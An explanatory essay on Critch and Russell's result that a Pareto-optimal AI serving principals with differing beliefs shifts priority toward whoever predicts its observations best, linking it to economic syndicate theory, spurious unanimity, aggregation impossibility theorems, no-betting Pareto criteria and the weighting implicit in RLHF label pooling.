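If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they assign equal probabilities to whatever the AI observes, so the probabilities cancel out and leave Harsanyi's fixed weights. The weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about things the AI never observes. For example, if Alice and Bob disagree about what happens after death, a kitchen robot should use Alice's view when serving Alice and Bob's when serving Bob, but nothing it observes will show who is right.

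The hidden coin, which nobody has to believe in, links the question of whose beliefs are true to the question of whose wishes deserve to count, which most people keep separate. Critch suggests that something similar may happen in people's minds. If someone's conduct is in effect a compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, then learning about the world will shift that person towards some of those values. To that person, the shift might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

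### What the starting weights settle

With equal starting weights, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. So the robot gives it to Alice, as the bet requires. Other starting weights lead to different bets:

| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
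|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | Share | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 18% to 82% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | All to Alice | Share | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

No starting weight makes the robot share the cake regardless of the cake's color. Critch explains that a policy is not Pareto-optimal if the AI could still rearrange its priorities to form a bet that both principals would accept.

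Alice and Bob each expect to gain influence from the arrangement. They start with equal weights. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that her share will rise to 90% and a 10% chance that it will fall to 10%, so on average she expects to have 82% of the weight after the robot sees the cake. Bob also expects to have 82%, which helps explain why such a policy is easy to agree on in advance.

The robot also has a reason to find out who is right. Suppose the cake is in a dark room. If the robot divides the cake unseen with equal weights, the best it can do is share it, which gives each principal 20. If it turns on the light first, it can settle the bet, which is worth 27 to each. It should therefore turn on the light even if doing so takes 6 units from each of them, although neither cares about the color. A shared AI could similarly spend a lot of effort investigating questions that matter only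 because its principals disagree about them.

The principals can negotiate only the starting weights, which explains the word "negotiable" in the title of Critch's paper. But these weights don't guarantee that each principal gains from the deal. If Alice's starting weight is 10%, she expects 18, so she should refuse if she could get 20 without the robot.

Weights alone may not identify the right policy. Suppose Bob has most of the bargaining power and only needs to offer Alice her 20. The Pareto-optimal choice is a lottery with a 2/9 chance of the policy worth 27 to each and a 7/9 chance of the policy worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. This gives Alice 20 and Bob about 28.6. The lottery is possible only if Alice's starting weight is 2/11, or about 18%, but at that weight the robot is indifferent between the two policies and every lottery over them. Critch lists this as an open problem. He suggests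 changing the utilities slightly so that the edge of the set of possible outcomes curves and each set of weights selects a single point.

### How fast the weights move

In the cake example, one observation changes the ratio of the weights by a factor of nine. Smaller disagreements change the ratio less with each observation, but the changes build up. Suppose the robot sees a new cake every day and 60% of them are red. Alice expects 60% to be red and Bob expects 50%. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each green one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

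The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201 per cake

After 100 cakes, the ratio has typically grown by a factor of e^2.01, or about 7.5. After 500, the factor is over 20,000. So an error of ten percentage points is enough to remove almost all of Bob's influence within a year and a half.

Luck still matters early on. If 55 or fewer of the first 100 cakes are red, Bob is ahead of Alice, even though her forecast is exactly right. The chance of this is about 18%. After 500 cakes, his chance of being ahead is only about 1%.

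The number 0.0201 is the *relative entropy* of the true frequencies with respect to Bob's forecast, which measures how far his probabilities are from the truth. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley use it to work out which traders in a market will survive. For a true probability p and a forecast q, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If both principals are wrong, the weight drifts towards the one with the lower relative entropy, at a rate equal to the difference between the two entropies. Suppose the true probability is 60%, Alice says 70% and Bob says 50%. Alice's relative entropy is 0.0226 and Bob's is 0.0201, so the weight drifts slowly towards Bob. After 1,000 cakes, the ratio has typically moved in his favor by a factor of about 11, and the robot mostly serves him even though his forecast was also wrong.

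These figures assume that Bob never learns. Suppose instead that he starts by considering every frequency of red cakes equally likely and updates his forecast after each cake. The table shows how much the ratio moves in Alice's favor if exactly 60% of the cakes are red.

| Cakes seen | Bob always says 50% | Bob learns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 500 | 24,000 | 18 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁸⁷ | 81 |

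At first, Bob loses slightly more influence by keeping an open mind than he would have with his stubborn guess. In the long run, his open mind saves most of his influence, because his forecasts get close to Alice's and the ratio then grows only with the square root of the number of cakes. But he never regains the influence he lost while learning. Lecture slides by Beker (2016), *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, include a general version of this result. Each unknown quantity a learner must estimate adds half the logarithm of the number of observations to the loss. Someone with more to learn therefore eventually loses out to someone with less, which seems harsh on a principal who was honest about not knowing.

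Even a moderate shift in the weights can change what the robot does. With the utilities from the cake example, it stops sharing once one weight is more than double the other. If Bob always says 50%, this takes about 35 cakes at the average rate, though a lucky or unlucky run could get there much sooner.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. It can move north, south, east or west. They gave the grid two kinds of goal, one for each principal. The principals also disagreed about the ice:

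- Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds.
- Principal 2 wanted the agent to reach goal 2 and believed that each move has a 0.2 chance of failing, in which case the agent slides to a neighboring square it didn't choose.

They turned the two sets of beliefs into a single problem with a hidden coin, as in the proof. They solved it approximately with *point-based value iteration*, which works out good actions for a sample of possible beliefs, in this case 331 points.

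In the first test, the ice was not slippery. The agent headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the odds in principal 1's favor by 1.25. After eight successes, the odds had grown about sixfold. At frame 9, the agent turned down and went to goal 1 instead.

In the second test, the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A principal who had assigned slipping even a 1% chance would have had their weight cut by a factor of 20, and later observations might have restored it. Anyone negotiating over such an AI should therefore be very reluctant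 to claim certainty about anything.

Desai and colleagues worried that a principal who is losing the bet might want to stop cooperating. To estimate the reward such a principal would expect, they ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's route, using that principal's beliefs, and averaged the rewards.

On slippery ice, principal 1 saw at once that the agent would never reach goal 1. On firm ice, principal 2 continued to expect a good result until frame 9, when its estimate fell sharply. Principal 2 has no particular reason to admit a mistake, since its own beliefs give a run of eight successful moves a chance of about 17%, and it can think it was unlucky. This does not settle whether the bet is fair or would still bind a principal in that position.

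The experiment shows that the method can be put into practice, and the agent behaved as the theorem requires, but the test was very small. Reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues pointed out that the agent could see its own position exactly, so only the coin was hidden from it. One also objected to the term "reinforcement learning", because the agent calculates its policy from models that the principals supply in advance instead of learning from rewards.

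### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is *common knowledge*. Both principals know the policy and each other's beliefs when they create the AI, each knows that the other knows, and so on. They must also have already taken each other's opinions into account, so the theorem applies only to the disagreement that remains. For example, if Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure the cake will be green, she might suspect that he has spoken to the baker, and then she should revise her own belief before agreeing to a bet.

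Real negotiators often have private information, and the rule can put the less informed side at a disadvantage. *New paper* (2017), an announcement of the result by Critch's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the rule gives a large advantage to whoever can best predict the AI's inputs. Critch wants principals to be able to trade information for influence. For example, Alice could accept a lower starting weight if Bob told her what he knows. He suggests that each might state their beliefs as a function of the other's, and that the AI could then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both functions. There may be several such pairs, and he leaves open how to choose between them.

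The AI must also know both principals' beliefs and utilities precisely. Few people could give a probability for every observation a household robot might make, and two governments would find it even harder to do so for a powerful AI. One reviewer pointed out that models exist for planning with imprecise probabilities, but the theorem doesn't use them. If the AI has to learn people's beliefs from what they say or do, its errors will affect the weights. For example, if it thinks Bob gave an event a 50% chance when he said 60%, and the event happens, Bob will get less influence than he should.

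Another assumption is *full memory*, meaning the AI's choices can depend on everything it has seen and done. An AI that forgot the cake's color could not settle the bet. But the AI can plan using just the current weights and each principal's up-to-date beliefs about the state of the world, without storing every camera image.

Finally, the principals do nothing after they create the AI. This is unrealistic, as Critch and Russell acknowledge, because people usually live alongside the systems that serve them. If Alice has bet on red, she has a reason to put red food coloring in the cake. The principals might also give new instructions, or offer the AI evidence selected to support their own predictions. Critch and Russell leave these possibilities to future work.

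Critch adds the more technical limitation that the model treats the AI as sharply separate from its environment, but other people may be able to copy or simulate an AI, then predict its choices and exploit them. He warns that the principals might unknowingly agree on a policy that is open to extortion.

### The same ratio in economics

Economists found the likelihood ratio in efficient agreements long before anyone applied it to AI. Robert Wilson studied the *syndicate*, a group of people who share the proceeds of a risky investment. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) derives a sequence of payments for a special case in which the group behaves like one person whose beliefs and attitude to risk combine those of the members. Wilson published a more general theory in 1968.

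The central condition, which Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, restate, resembles the recursion. In a Pareto-optimal agreement, the following product must be the same for every member in every situation that might arise:

member's weight × probability the member gave that situation × member's marginal utility

*Marginal utility* is the value of receiving slightly more money. If Alice thought a situation was more likely than Bob did, her marginal utility in that situation must be lower than if they had agreed, so she must get more of the money there.

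How much more she gets depends on her attitude to risk. Suppose Alice and Bob can cut the cake anywhere and have equal weights, and the cake turns out to be red. If their utility is the logarithm of the amount of cake, they divide it in proportion to the probabilities they gave to red, and Alice gets 90%. If their utility is the square root of the amount, which means they are less cautious, they divide it in proportion to the squares of those probabilities, and she gets almost 99%. The likelihood ratio is 9 in both cases, but less cautious people bet more on the same difference in beliefs.

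Wilson also asked when a group with different beliefs can act like a single person with one set of beliefs and one utility function. He concluded that it can do so only if, in each situation, every member's share is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius found a three-person counterexample and revised the theory in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983). They also give an example of two people, one with logarithmic utility and one with square-root utility, who can't act like a single person in this sense at all.

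The hidden coin avoids this difficulty. The imaginary decision-maker in the AI theorem exists whatever the principals' utilities are, because its goal can depend on how the world works. This makes it useful for calculation, but there is often no way to separate what a shared AI "believes" from what it "wants".

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) later studied this process in economies where traders with different beliefs divide a supply of goods over an unlimited time. In any Pareto-optimal allocation, only beliefs and patience determine whether a trader survives or their share shrinks towards nothing. Attitudes to risk affect the size of the bets, but not who survives.

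Their 2008 survey contains an example that matches the AI theorem almost exactly. If all traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, their shares of total wealth change after each event just as a Bayesian's confidence in competing hypotheses would. Prices then equal the probabilities this Bayesian would assign. In the AI theorem, priority weights take the place of wealth shares.

Patience can outweigh accuracy. A trader's *survival index* is the logarithm of their discount factor minus the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to their beliefs. The discount factor is the value today of a unit of utility next period. Suppose an event has a 60% probability each period, and Alice knows this but has a discount factor of 0.96. Bob believes the probability is 50% and has a discount factor of 0.98. Relative to Alice's index, Bob's greater patience raises his by 0.0206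 and his error lowers it by 0.0201, so he ends up with almost everything. The same could happen with a shared AI. The evidence would still shift priority to Alice, but if Bob cares much more about the distant future, the AI would increasingly serve him in later periods.

Blume and Easley show that the better forecaster may not win everything when traders can't bet on every outcome, because the allocation may then not be Pareto-optimal. In one of their examples, as Beker reports, the trader with correct beliefs is driven out. Beker and Espino found in 2011 that, for some kinds of beliefs, a trader who never learns the truth can survive alongside one who does. Whether the better forecaster wins everything therefore depends on conditions, even though the formula for the weights does not change.

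Economists are still extending this work. *Risk sharing under heterogeneous beliefs without convexity* (2024), for example, gives a simple sufficient condition for optimal risk sharing to exist among people who assess risk in ways that standard expected utility doesn't cover.

Neither Critch and Russell's paper nor the one by Desai and colleagues cites this economic literature. Both state that related work on decisions with several objectives had not dealt with principals who have different beliefs. This may be true of the computer science they surveyed, but the basic idea that efficient agreements settle bets was already about fifty years old.

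They extended it to an agent that acts. In Blume and Easley's economies, the traders' actions don't affect how events unfold, and the traders divide a single good. A household robot, however, influences what it will see next, and its principals may care about anything that happens, including things that can't be divided. The recursion covers these cases, and the hidden coin turns a problem with two principals into one that existing planning software can solve, at least when the problem is small.

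Critch and Russell hope that policies of this kind will make people more willing to share AI systems, such as an office assistant for a team, household robots for a family or a security system for several countries. They are most concerned about two states that might otherwise race to build separate military systems. An offer that each side values at 27 is more attractive than one it values at 20, and states that disagree strongly about the future expect to gain the most from such offers.

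## Whether agreement counts when it rests on conflicting beliefs

Critch told Filan in 2020 that his theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal AI must do and is not a recommendation to build one. He also called it partly a negative result, because it can lead to many bad outcomes. The most likely harm he could think of was that someone would simply run the formula. Everyone would gladly agree to this, because the arrangement would look great according to their own beliefs, and the people whose beliefs were wrong would then do very badly.

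His example was the software used to record the interview. Suppose Critch assumes the company behind it handles data carefully, while Filan knows it doesn't. Critch agrees to the interview and later learns that somebody has used the recording to listen to his neighbors. He cooperated because of a mistaken belief, and he is then harmed by that mistake. A shared AI could settle a small bet of this kind every second for as long as it runs.

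Critch therefore sees a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Betting makes a deal easier to agree on, but it moves control to whoever forecasts best. He thinks fixing the weights would lose some cooperation, and that a fair system would need further constraints even then.

### Sharing information first

A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann suggests that such bets shouldn't arise between rational people. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior beliefs, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, so Alice could not stay at 90% while Bob stayed at 10%.

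Critch thinks both assumptions are far from true. People have different genes, cultures and educations, so they don't start from the same beliefs. They also rarely know exactly what they disagree about. Two people arguing about privacy from AI may narrow their dispute to whether people will end up distressed, without noticing that one of them counts feeling a little sweaty as distress and the other doesn't.

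The first answer is consistent with his theorem, which allows different priors. The second is harder to reconcile with the theorem, which also assumes common knowledge of what each principal believes. If most lasting disagreements hide a misunderstanding, as he suspects, a shared AI will settle many bets in which the principals disagree only about what words mean. For example, Alice could lose most of her influence because she was counting orange cakes as red.

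Critch's remedy is to share information before fixing the policy. An AI should leave people's preferences alone, but people can improve one another's beliefs by talking. He wants researchers to design ways for the institutions that govern powerful AI to share information, perhaps with a small reward for those who knew more at the start.

The reward matters because a principal can lose by being honest. Suppose Alice has spoken to the baker and knows that the cake is red, while Bob thinks she is guessing. If she keeps quiet, the bet gives her the whole cake, worth 30. If she convinces him, they have nothing left to bet on, so with equal weights the robot shares the cake and she gets 20. By keeping quiet, she gains 10 and Bob loses 20.

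Bob could give up some of his starting weight in exchange for Alice's information. Suppose her evidence makes red 90% likely and would persuade him. They would then both value the bet at 27 for her and 3 for him. Giving her the whole cake with 80% probability, and sharing it otherwise, is worth 28 to her and 4 to him, so both should prefer it. But before Bob hears the evidence, he thinks the bet is worth 27 to him, so he won't swap it for something worth 4. A rule about sharing information would be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will have the useful facts.

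### When the loser wants to renegotiate

Critch and Russell also note that the benefits depend on the principals still upholding the contract after the AI has settled its bets. If the cake turns out red, Bob gets nothing and would like to go back to sharing. Alice has no reason to agree, since any change that helps him leaves her with less.

Bob therefore needs leverage, such as an off switch. Suppose that, whatever the color, the loser can cause enough trouble to insist on an expected utility of at least 8. After seeing a red cake, the best the robot can do for Alice is to give her the whole cake with probability 60% and share it otherwise. She then expects 26 and Bob expects 8. Before anyone sees the cake, each expects

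0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 8 = 24.2

instead of 27. If the loser can insist on 20, the bet disappears altogether. Principals who can't bind themselves therefore gain less from betting, and two states with armies may find it very hard to bind themselves.

Weak commitment has the benefit of protecting whichever principal turns out to be wrong. The principals could also deliberately write the same minimum into the policy. Guaranteeing the loser 8 lowers each principal's expected payoff by 2.8, which seems a fairly small reduction for a form of the fairness that Critch wants.

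The losing side also has the strongest reason to tamper with what the AI sees. Alice already expects 27, so she thinks adding red food coloring would gain her only 3. But if Bob sees a red cake before the robot does, adding green coloring would gain him 30.

### The duel

So far the complaint has been about what happens after the bet. Some economists object to counting the agreement in the first place. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. The duel appeals to a man who is more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure of winning, and each is 85% sure, so each expects to gain

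0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

One of them will nevertheless die, and their total utility will be −4 whoever wins.

The two men agree to fight because they want opposite outcomes and each expects the one he wants. Either man would refuse if he adopted the other's forecast. Philippe Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity* in a 1997 working paper, where he argued that the Pareto principle loses its force when people reach the same choice for incompatible reasons. Gilboa and his co-authors claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favor the duel, not that somebody should stop it.

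Beliefs differ from tastes here because beliefs can be wrong. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, illustrate this with two trades that have identical mathematics:

- Two people each have an apple and a banana. One values an apple at two bananas, and the other values a banana at two apples. They swap, so that one has both apples and the other has both bananas.
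- Two people each have a dollar. One thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and the other thinks the chance is 1/3. They bet, so that one gets both dollars if the price is above $100 and the other gets both if it isn't.

In both cases, one person's utility is (2/3)x₁ + (1/3)x₂ and the other's is (1/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are amounts of the two fruits, or of money in the two situations. Each trade makes both people better off in their own judgment. But at least one of the oil traders must be wrong about the odds, while the fruit traders can both be right about what they like.

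People can also agree spuriously on a procedure. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example in which supporters of an amendment think more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, and opponents think the same about theirs, so both groups welcome a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. The principals of a shared AI might agree on its voting rule because of similarly incompatible beliefs.

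### Why a single belief leads to a dictator

A designer might want an AI that respects every agreement among its principals and also acts on one set of beliefs and one utility function. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1979 that these aims conflict, and Mongin proved a version of the result in 1995 for the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Brandl (2020) states Mongin's theorem clearly in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. If the principals and the AI all maximize expected utility, each with their own beliefs, and the AI follows every unanimous preference, then its preferences must be those of a single principal. The exceptions are groups whose members all have the same beliefs or all have the same utility function.

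A short argument shows why if each principal cares about something the others don't. Suppose only Alice cares about an apple and only Bob cares about a strawberry.

1. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red. She is therefore indifferent between a ticket that pays an apple if it is red and a lottery with a 90% chance of an apple.
2. Bob doesn't care about apples, so he is indifferent too.
3. The AI must then also be indifferent. If it gives any weight to Alice's apple, it must believe that red is 90% likely.
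4. By the same argument with strawberries, if it gives any weight to Bob, it must believe that red is 10% likely.

The AI can't hold both beliefs, so it must ignore one of them. The argument holds only if the AI has a single belief and a single utility function, the principals' tastes differ enough, and unanimity counts even where beliefs differ. Unlike in the duel, only one person has anything at stake in each comparison.

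Later work has tried giving the AI a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The AI then ranks one option at least as high as another only if the first does at least as well under every probability in the set. Danan and three co-authors showed in 2016 that such an AI can give every principal some weight only if at least one probability is plausible to all of them. If Alice considers anything from 50% to 90% plausible and Bob anything from 10% to 60%, the AI can use the range they share, 50% to 60%.

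Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, finds that this escape is fragile. He lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. Each probability p has a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible ones. A person then ranks option f at least as high as option g if, for every p,

expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

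If the AI's preferences also have this form and the principals' tastes are diverse, the AI must ignore at least one of them unless they all share a *most* plausible probability. Overlapping ranges are no longer enough. If Alice's single best guess is 60% and Bob's is 59%, one of them gets no weight, no matter how plausible each finds the other's figure.

A shared range of beliefs may not help either. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study agreement among people who sometimes reserve judgment. Under their principle, if no principal ranks one option at least as high as another, the AI must not do so either. They illustrate the problem with two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform that gives Ann 30 in situation A and −70 in situation B, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives each of them 0. Ann and Bob both consider any probability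 of A from 20% to 80% plausible.

Ann can't rank the status quo at least as high as the reform, because at 80% the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to her. Bob can't either, because at 20% it is worth 10 to him. Under this principle, the AI therefore must not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. But the reform gives them an average of −20 in both situations, so an AI that weights them equally would favor the status quo whatever it believed. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, in general, an AI following this principle can count only one principal's tastes unless everyone it counts has the same single probability.

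This agreement is spurious too, because Ann and Bob rely on opposite ends of the same range. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) covers the case where the probabilities are known and people are unsure only about their tastes. The same principle then leads to weighted sums and no dictator, which suggests that the problem comes from uncertainty about the facts and not from indecision.

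### How moving weights avoid the impossibility

An AI with moving weights follows every unanimous preference and still gives both principals weight. It can do this because the hidden coin determines its belief and its utility function together, so it has no single belief paired with a single utility function.

Such an AI treats red as 90% likely when Alice's apple is at stake and as 10% likely when Bob's strawberry is, so the argument about the tickets causes no contradiction. However, the AI has no single probability for red that applies to both principals.

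It also accepts every spurious agreement. A robot that served both duelists and gave them equal weight would score the duel at 0.1 and no duel at 0, so it would help them duel.

The Bayesian formula may make this kind of AI look more reasonable than it is, because it is sensible to trust a poor forecaster less. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) describes two experts forecasting a disease outbreak. Alice gives a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. We then learn that an outbreak has occurred. If we update each forecast and then average them, we think mild and severe are equally likely. But Alice had given an outbreak only a 10% chance, so we have reason to doubt her. If we average the original forecasts and then update, the chance of a mild outbreak is only about 9%.

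That calculation shifts trust between experts in the same way as the theorem shifts priority between principals. But Yang's experts supply only forecasts, so an AI can learn whose forecasts to use without changing how much weight it gives each person's interests. Nothing in the example suggests that Alice's health should now matter less than Bob's.

### Agreement where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues (2004) keep the single belief and utility function but weaken the Pareto principle. Their *restricted Pareto condition* requires the AI to be indifferent between two options when all the principals are, but only if the principals agree on the probability of every outcome under each option.

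This condition holds exactly when the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities (plus a constant) and its belief is a weighted average of theirs. The first part is Harsanyi's theorem again. The second is more surprising, since the condition doesn't mention averaging beliefs. The proof of the second part starts with an event that everyone considers 50% likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't, so the AI must be indifferent too, which means it also gives the event a probability of 50%. The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities.

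The condition doesn't guarantee positive weights or specify their values. Brandl adds further axioms, including equal treatment of the principals, and derives a specific rule that averages everyone's beliefs equally, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up. The robot then assigns equal probability to the cake being red or green. The bet is worth 15 to each person on the original scale, so the robot shares the cake. It also opposes the duel, which it expects to be worth −2 to each man.

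*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted Pareto condition can conflict with what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information, even when they already agree on the relevant probability. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. Alice has learned that it isn't in the first, and Bob that it isn't in the third, so each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in the second. They both prefer a certain 6 units each to a gamble that pays each of them 10 if the prize is in the second box. The restricted condition would make the AI follow this shared preference and take the 6. But together they know that the prize is in the second box. Anyone who knows which box each has ruled out can work this out, so an AI should pool their information before it counts even agreement that rests on a shared probability.

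### The no-betting condition

Requiring agreement on every probability excludes many ordinary deals. In an example from the 2013 paper, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to put up the million for half the profit. At 30% his expected gain is

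0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million

and at 90% it is larger. Agnes gains at either probability because she risks nothing. They disagree, but the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose a test with two parts. A change from option g to option f passes if

- everyone with something at stake prefers f by their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one probability distribution p such that, if they all believed it, everyone with something at stake would still prefer f.

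Nobody has to hold the shared belief in fact. Agnes and Barry pass, since either person's belief will do.

The cake bet fails because no single probability makes both Alice and Bob prefer it to sharing. Alice prefers the bet only if 30p > 20, where p is the probability of red, which means p > 2/3. Bob prefers it only if 30(1 − p) > 20, which means p < 1/3. The duel fails by a wider margin, because one man needs his chance of winning to be above 5/6 and the other needs that same chance to be below 1/6.

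A pure bet cannot pass the shared-belief test if everyone starts with a guaranteed amount of money and each person dislikes risk or is neutral about it. To gain under the shared belief, each would have to expect more money than they started with. But a bet only moves money between them, so their expected amounts can't add up to more than the original total.

Equivalently, a change passes the second part of the test exactly when, for every way of weighting the people involved, it raises the weighted sum in at least one possible situation. Everyone expects to gain from the cake bet and from the duel, but with equal weights both are certain to lower the total. The bet lowers it from 40 to 30 whether the cake is red or green, and the duel lowers it from 0 to −4 whoever wins.

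| Instruction to the AI | Cake | Duel | Agnes's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every agreement, with moving weights | Gives it all to whoever predicted the color | Helps it go ahead | Funds it |
| Average the beliefs and add the utilities, with equal weights | Shares it | Opposes it | Funds it |
| Apply the no-betting test | Finds no reason to move from sharing to the bet | Finds no reason to start it | Approves the deal |

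The last instruction is incomplete. A move from sharing to the bet fails the test, but so does a move back, because both people prefer the bet. The result also depends on the baseline. If Alice and Bob would each have only 10 without the robot, they both gain from the bet at a shared probability of 50%, so the bet passes as an improvement on having no robot. An AI that made only this comparison could go straight to the bet. To avoid this, it would have to test each policy against the other available policies as well as the original baseline.

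An AI with a single belief still can't follow every preference that passes the no-betting test. Only Alice has anything at stake when the AI compares the apple ticket with an 85% chance of an apple, so her preference for the ticket passes. Bob's preference for a strawberry ticket that pays on green passes for the same reason. An AI that gives both of them weight would have to assign more than 85% probability to red and more than 85% to green, which is impossible. The test can therefore screen proposed changes, but it can't supply a complete ranking for an AI that reasons in the standard way.

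Asking for one forecast under which all the parties gain is a practical screen because it doesn't require knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks the parties to a large financial deal for such a forecast. A developer could ask the same of two companies that want to share an AI.

A policy could be drafted to get around this test. Suppose it adds that if the cake is blue, the robot will provide a second one so that each person gets a whole cake. Neither person thinks a blue cake is possible. But under a shared belief of 30% red, 30% green and 40% blue, each would expect 21, so the bet passes. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask for care in defining the possible situations.

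Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this loophole by considering only mixtures of the beliefs that people actually hold, all of which would give blue a probability of zero. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if the parties contradict one another, at least one is wrong, so all of them may be wrong even about what they agree on. This is a fair point about markets, but when the principals write an AI's policy themselves, the loophole seems a greater danger than the possibility that they are all wrong.

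Brunnermeier and his co-authors also offer a criterion that goes further. Under this criterion, an arrangement is inefficient if, for every mixture of the parties' beliefs, some alternative would be better for everyone. The bet is inefficient in this sense. At a shared probability of 50%, the bet is worth 15 to each party, and sharing is worth 20 to each. At 90%, the bet is worth 27 to one and 3 to the other, and the lottery that Alice and Bob could have used to pay for information is worth 28 and 4.

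### Whether adults may bet

One could object that all these conditions are paternalistic. Alice and Bob are adults who know that they disagree, and both want the bet. An AI that averages their beliefs and insists on sharing leaves each of them 7 units worse off by their own estimates, because it relies on a 50% forecast that neither of them believes. It may also achieve little, since they can still bet $100 with each other privately.

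In the interview, Filan pointed out that people trade shares while holding different beliefs, and that the stock market seems stable and roughly does its job. Critch disputed that people are broadly happy with it, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests against the wealth of the top 1%. He wouldn't abolish the market, but he worries that it concentrates resources among those best at predicting it. He could imagine a future in which people have a right to informed trade, as they now have a right to education. Filan replied that informing everyone fully could take a lot of resources, and that people can't always put what they know into words.

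Filan also noted that investors who know little can buy an index fund, which holds a share of the whole market. A shared AI could offer something similar. If Bob doesn't want to bet, he could ask the robot to use Alice's forecast for both of them, and his weight would then never change. This would give him a choice about whether to bet, although the robot would also use Alice's forecast when deciding what is good for him.

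The paternalism objection seems strong when a cake is at stake and much weaker for a long-lived AI. A principal who has signed the policy can't quit after repeated losses, as a poker player can, and keeps betting until the AI stops. The principal is also betting influence over everything the AI will do later, including matters unrelated to the original disagreement.

Governments would also be betting on behalf of other people. Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is especially strong for institutions that manage other people's money, and they would be troubled if two pension funds made a trade that failed their test. Two states that share a powerful AI are in much the same position. If one government's forecasts prove wrong, its citizens lose their say over the AI, including those who never believed the forecasts and those born after it signed the agreement.

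## Pareto constraints in training language models

A chatbot's developer usually asks many paid labelers to compare answers, pools their choices and trains on the result. This process gives weights to the people involved, and those weights depend largely on who did the labeling. Nobody negotiates them, whereas two governments could negotiate the starting weights for an AI they share.

### How pooling sets the weights

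The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Labelers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score r. The usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a labeler picks answer x over answer y with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))), so a larger gap in scores makes the choice more predictable.
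3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, while keeping it close to its starting version.

The second step fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, regardless of who made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the result the utility of a "mythical user".

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works out how much weight real people get. In its simplified setting, the AI chooses between two answers at a time, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as length or politeness. If users ask the same mix of questions that the labelers saw, the trained model is as good for each person, on average, as one that draws a random labeler for each question and copies that labeler's choice. A person's weight on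 a topic is therefore their share of the labels on it, and a user who never labels anything gets no weight. If 70% of the labels on medical questions come from one country, that country's labelers together get 70% of the weight on those questions.

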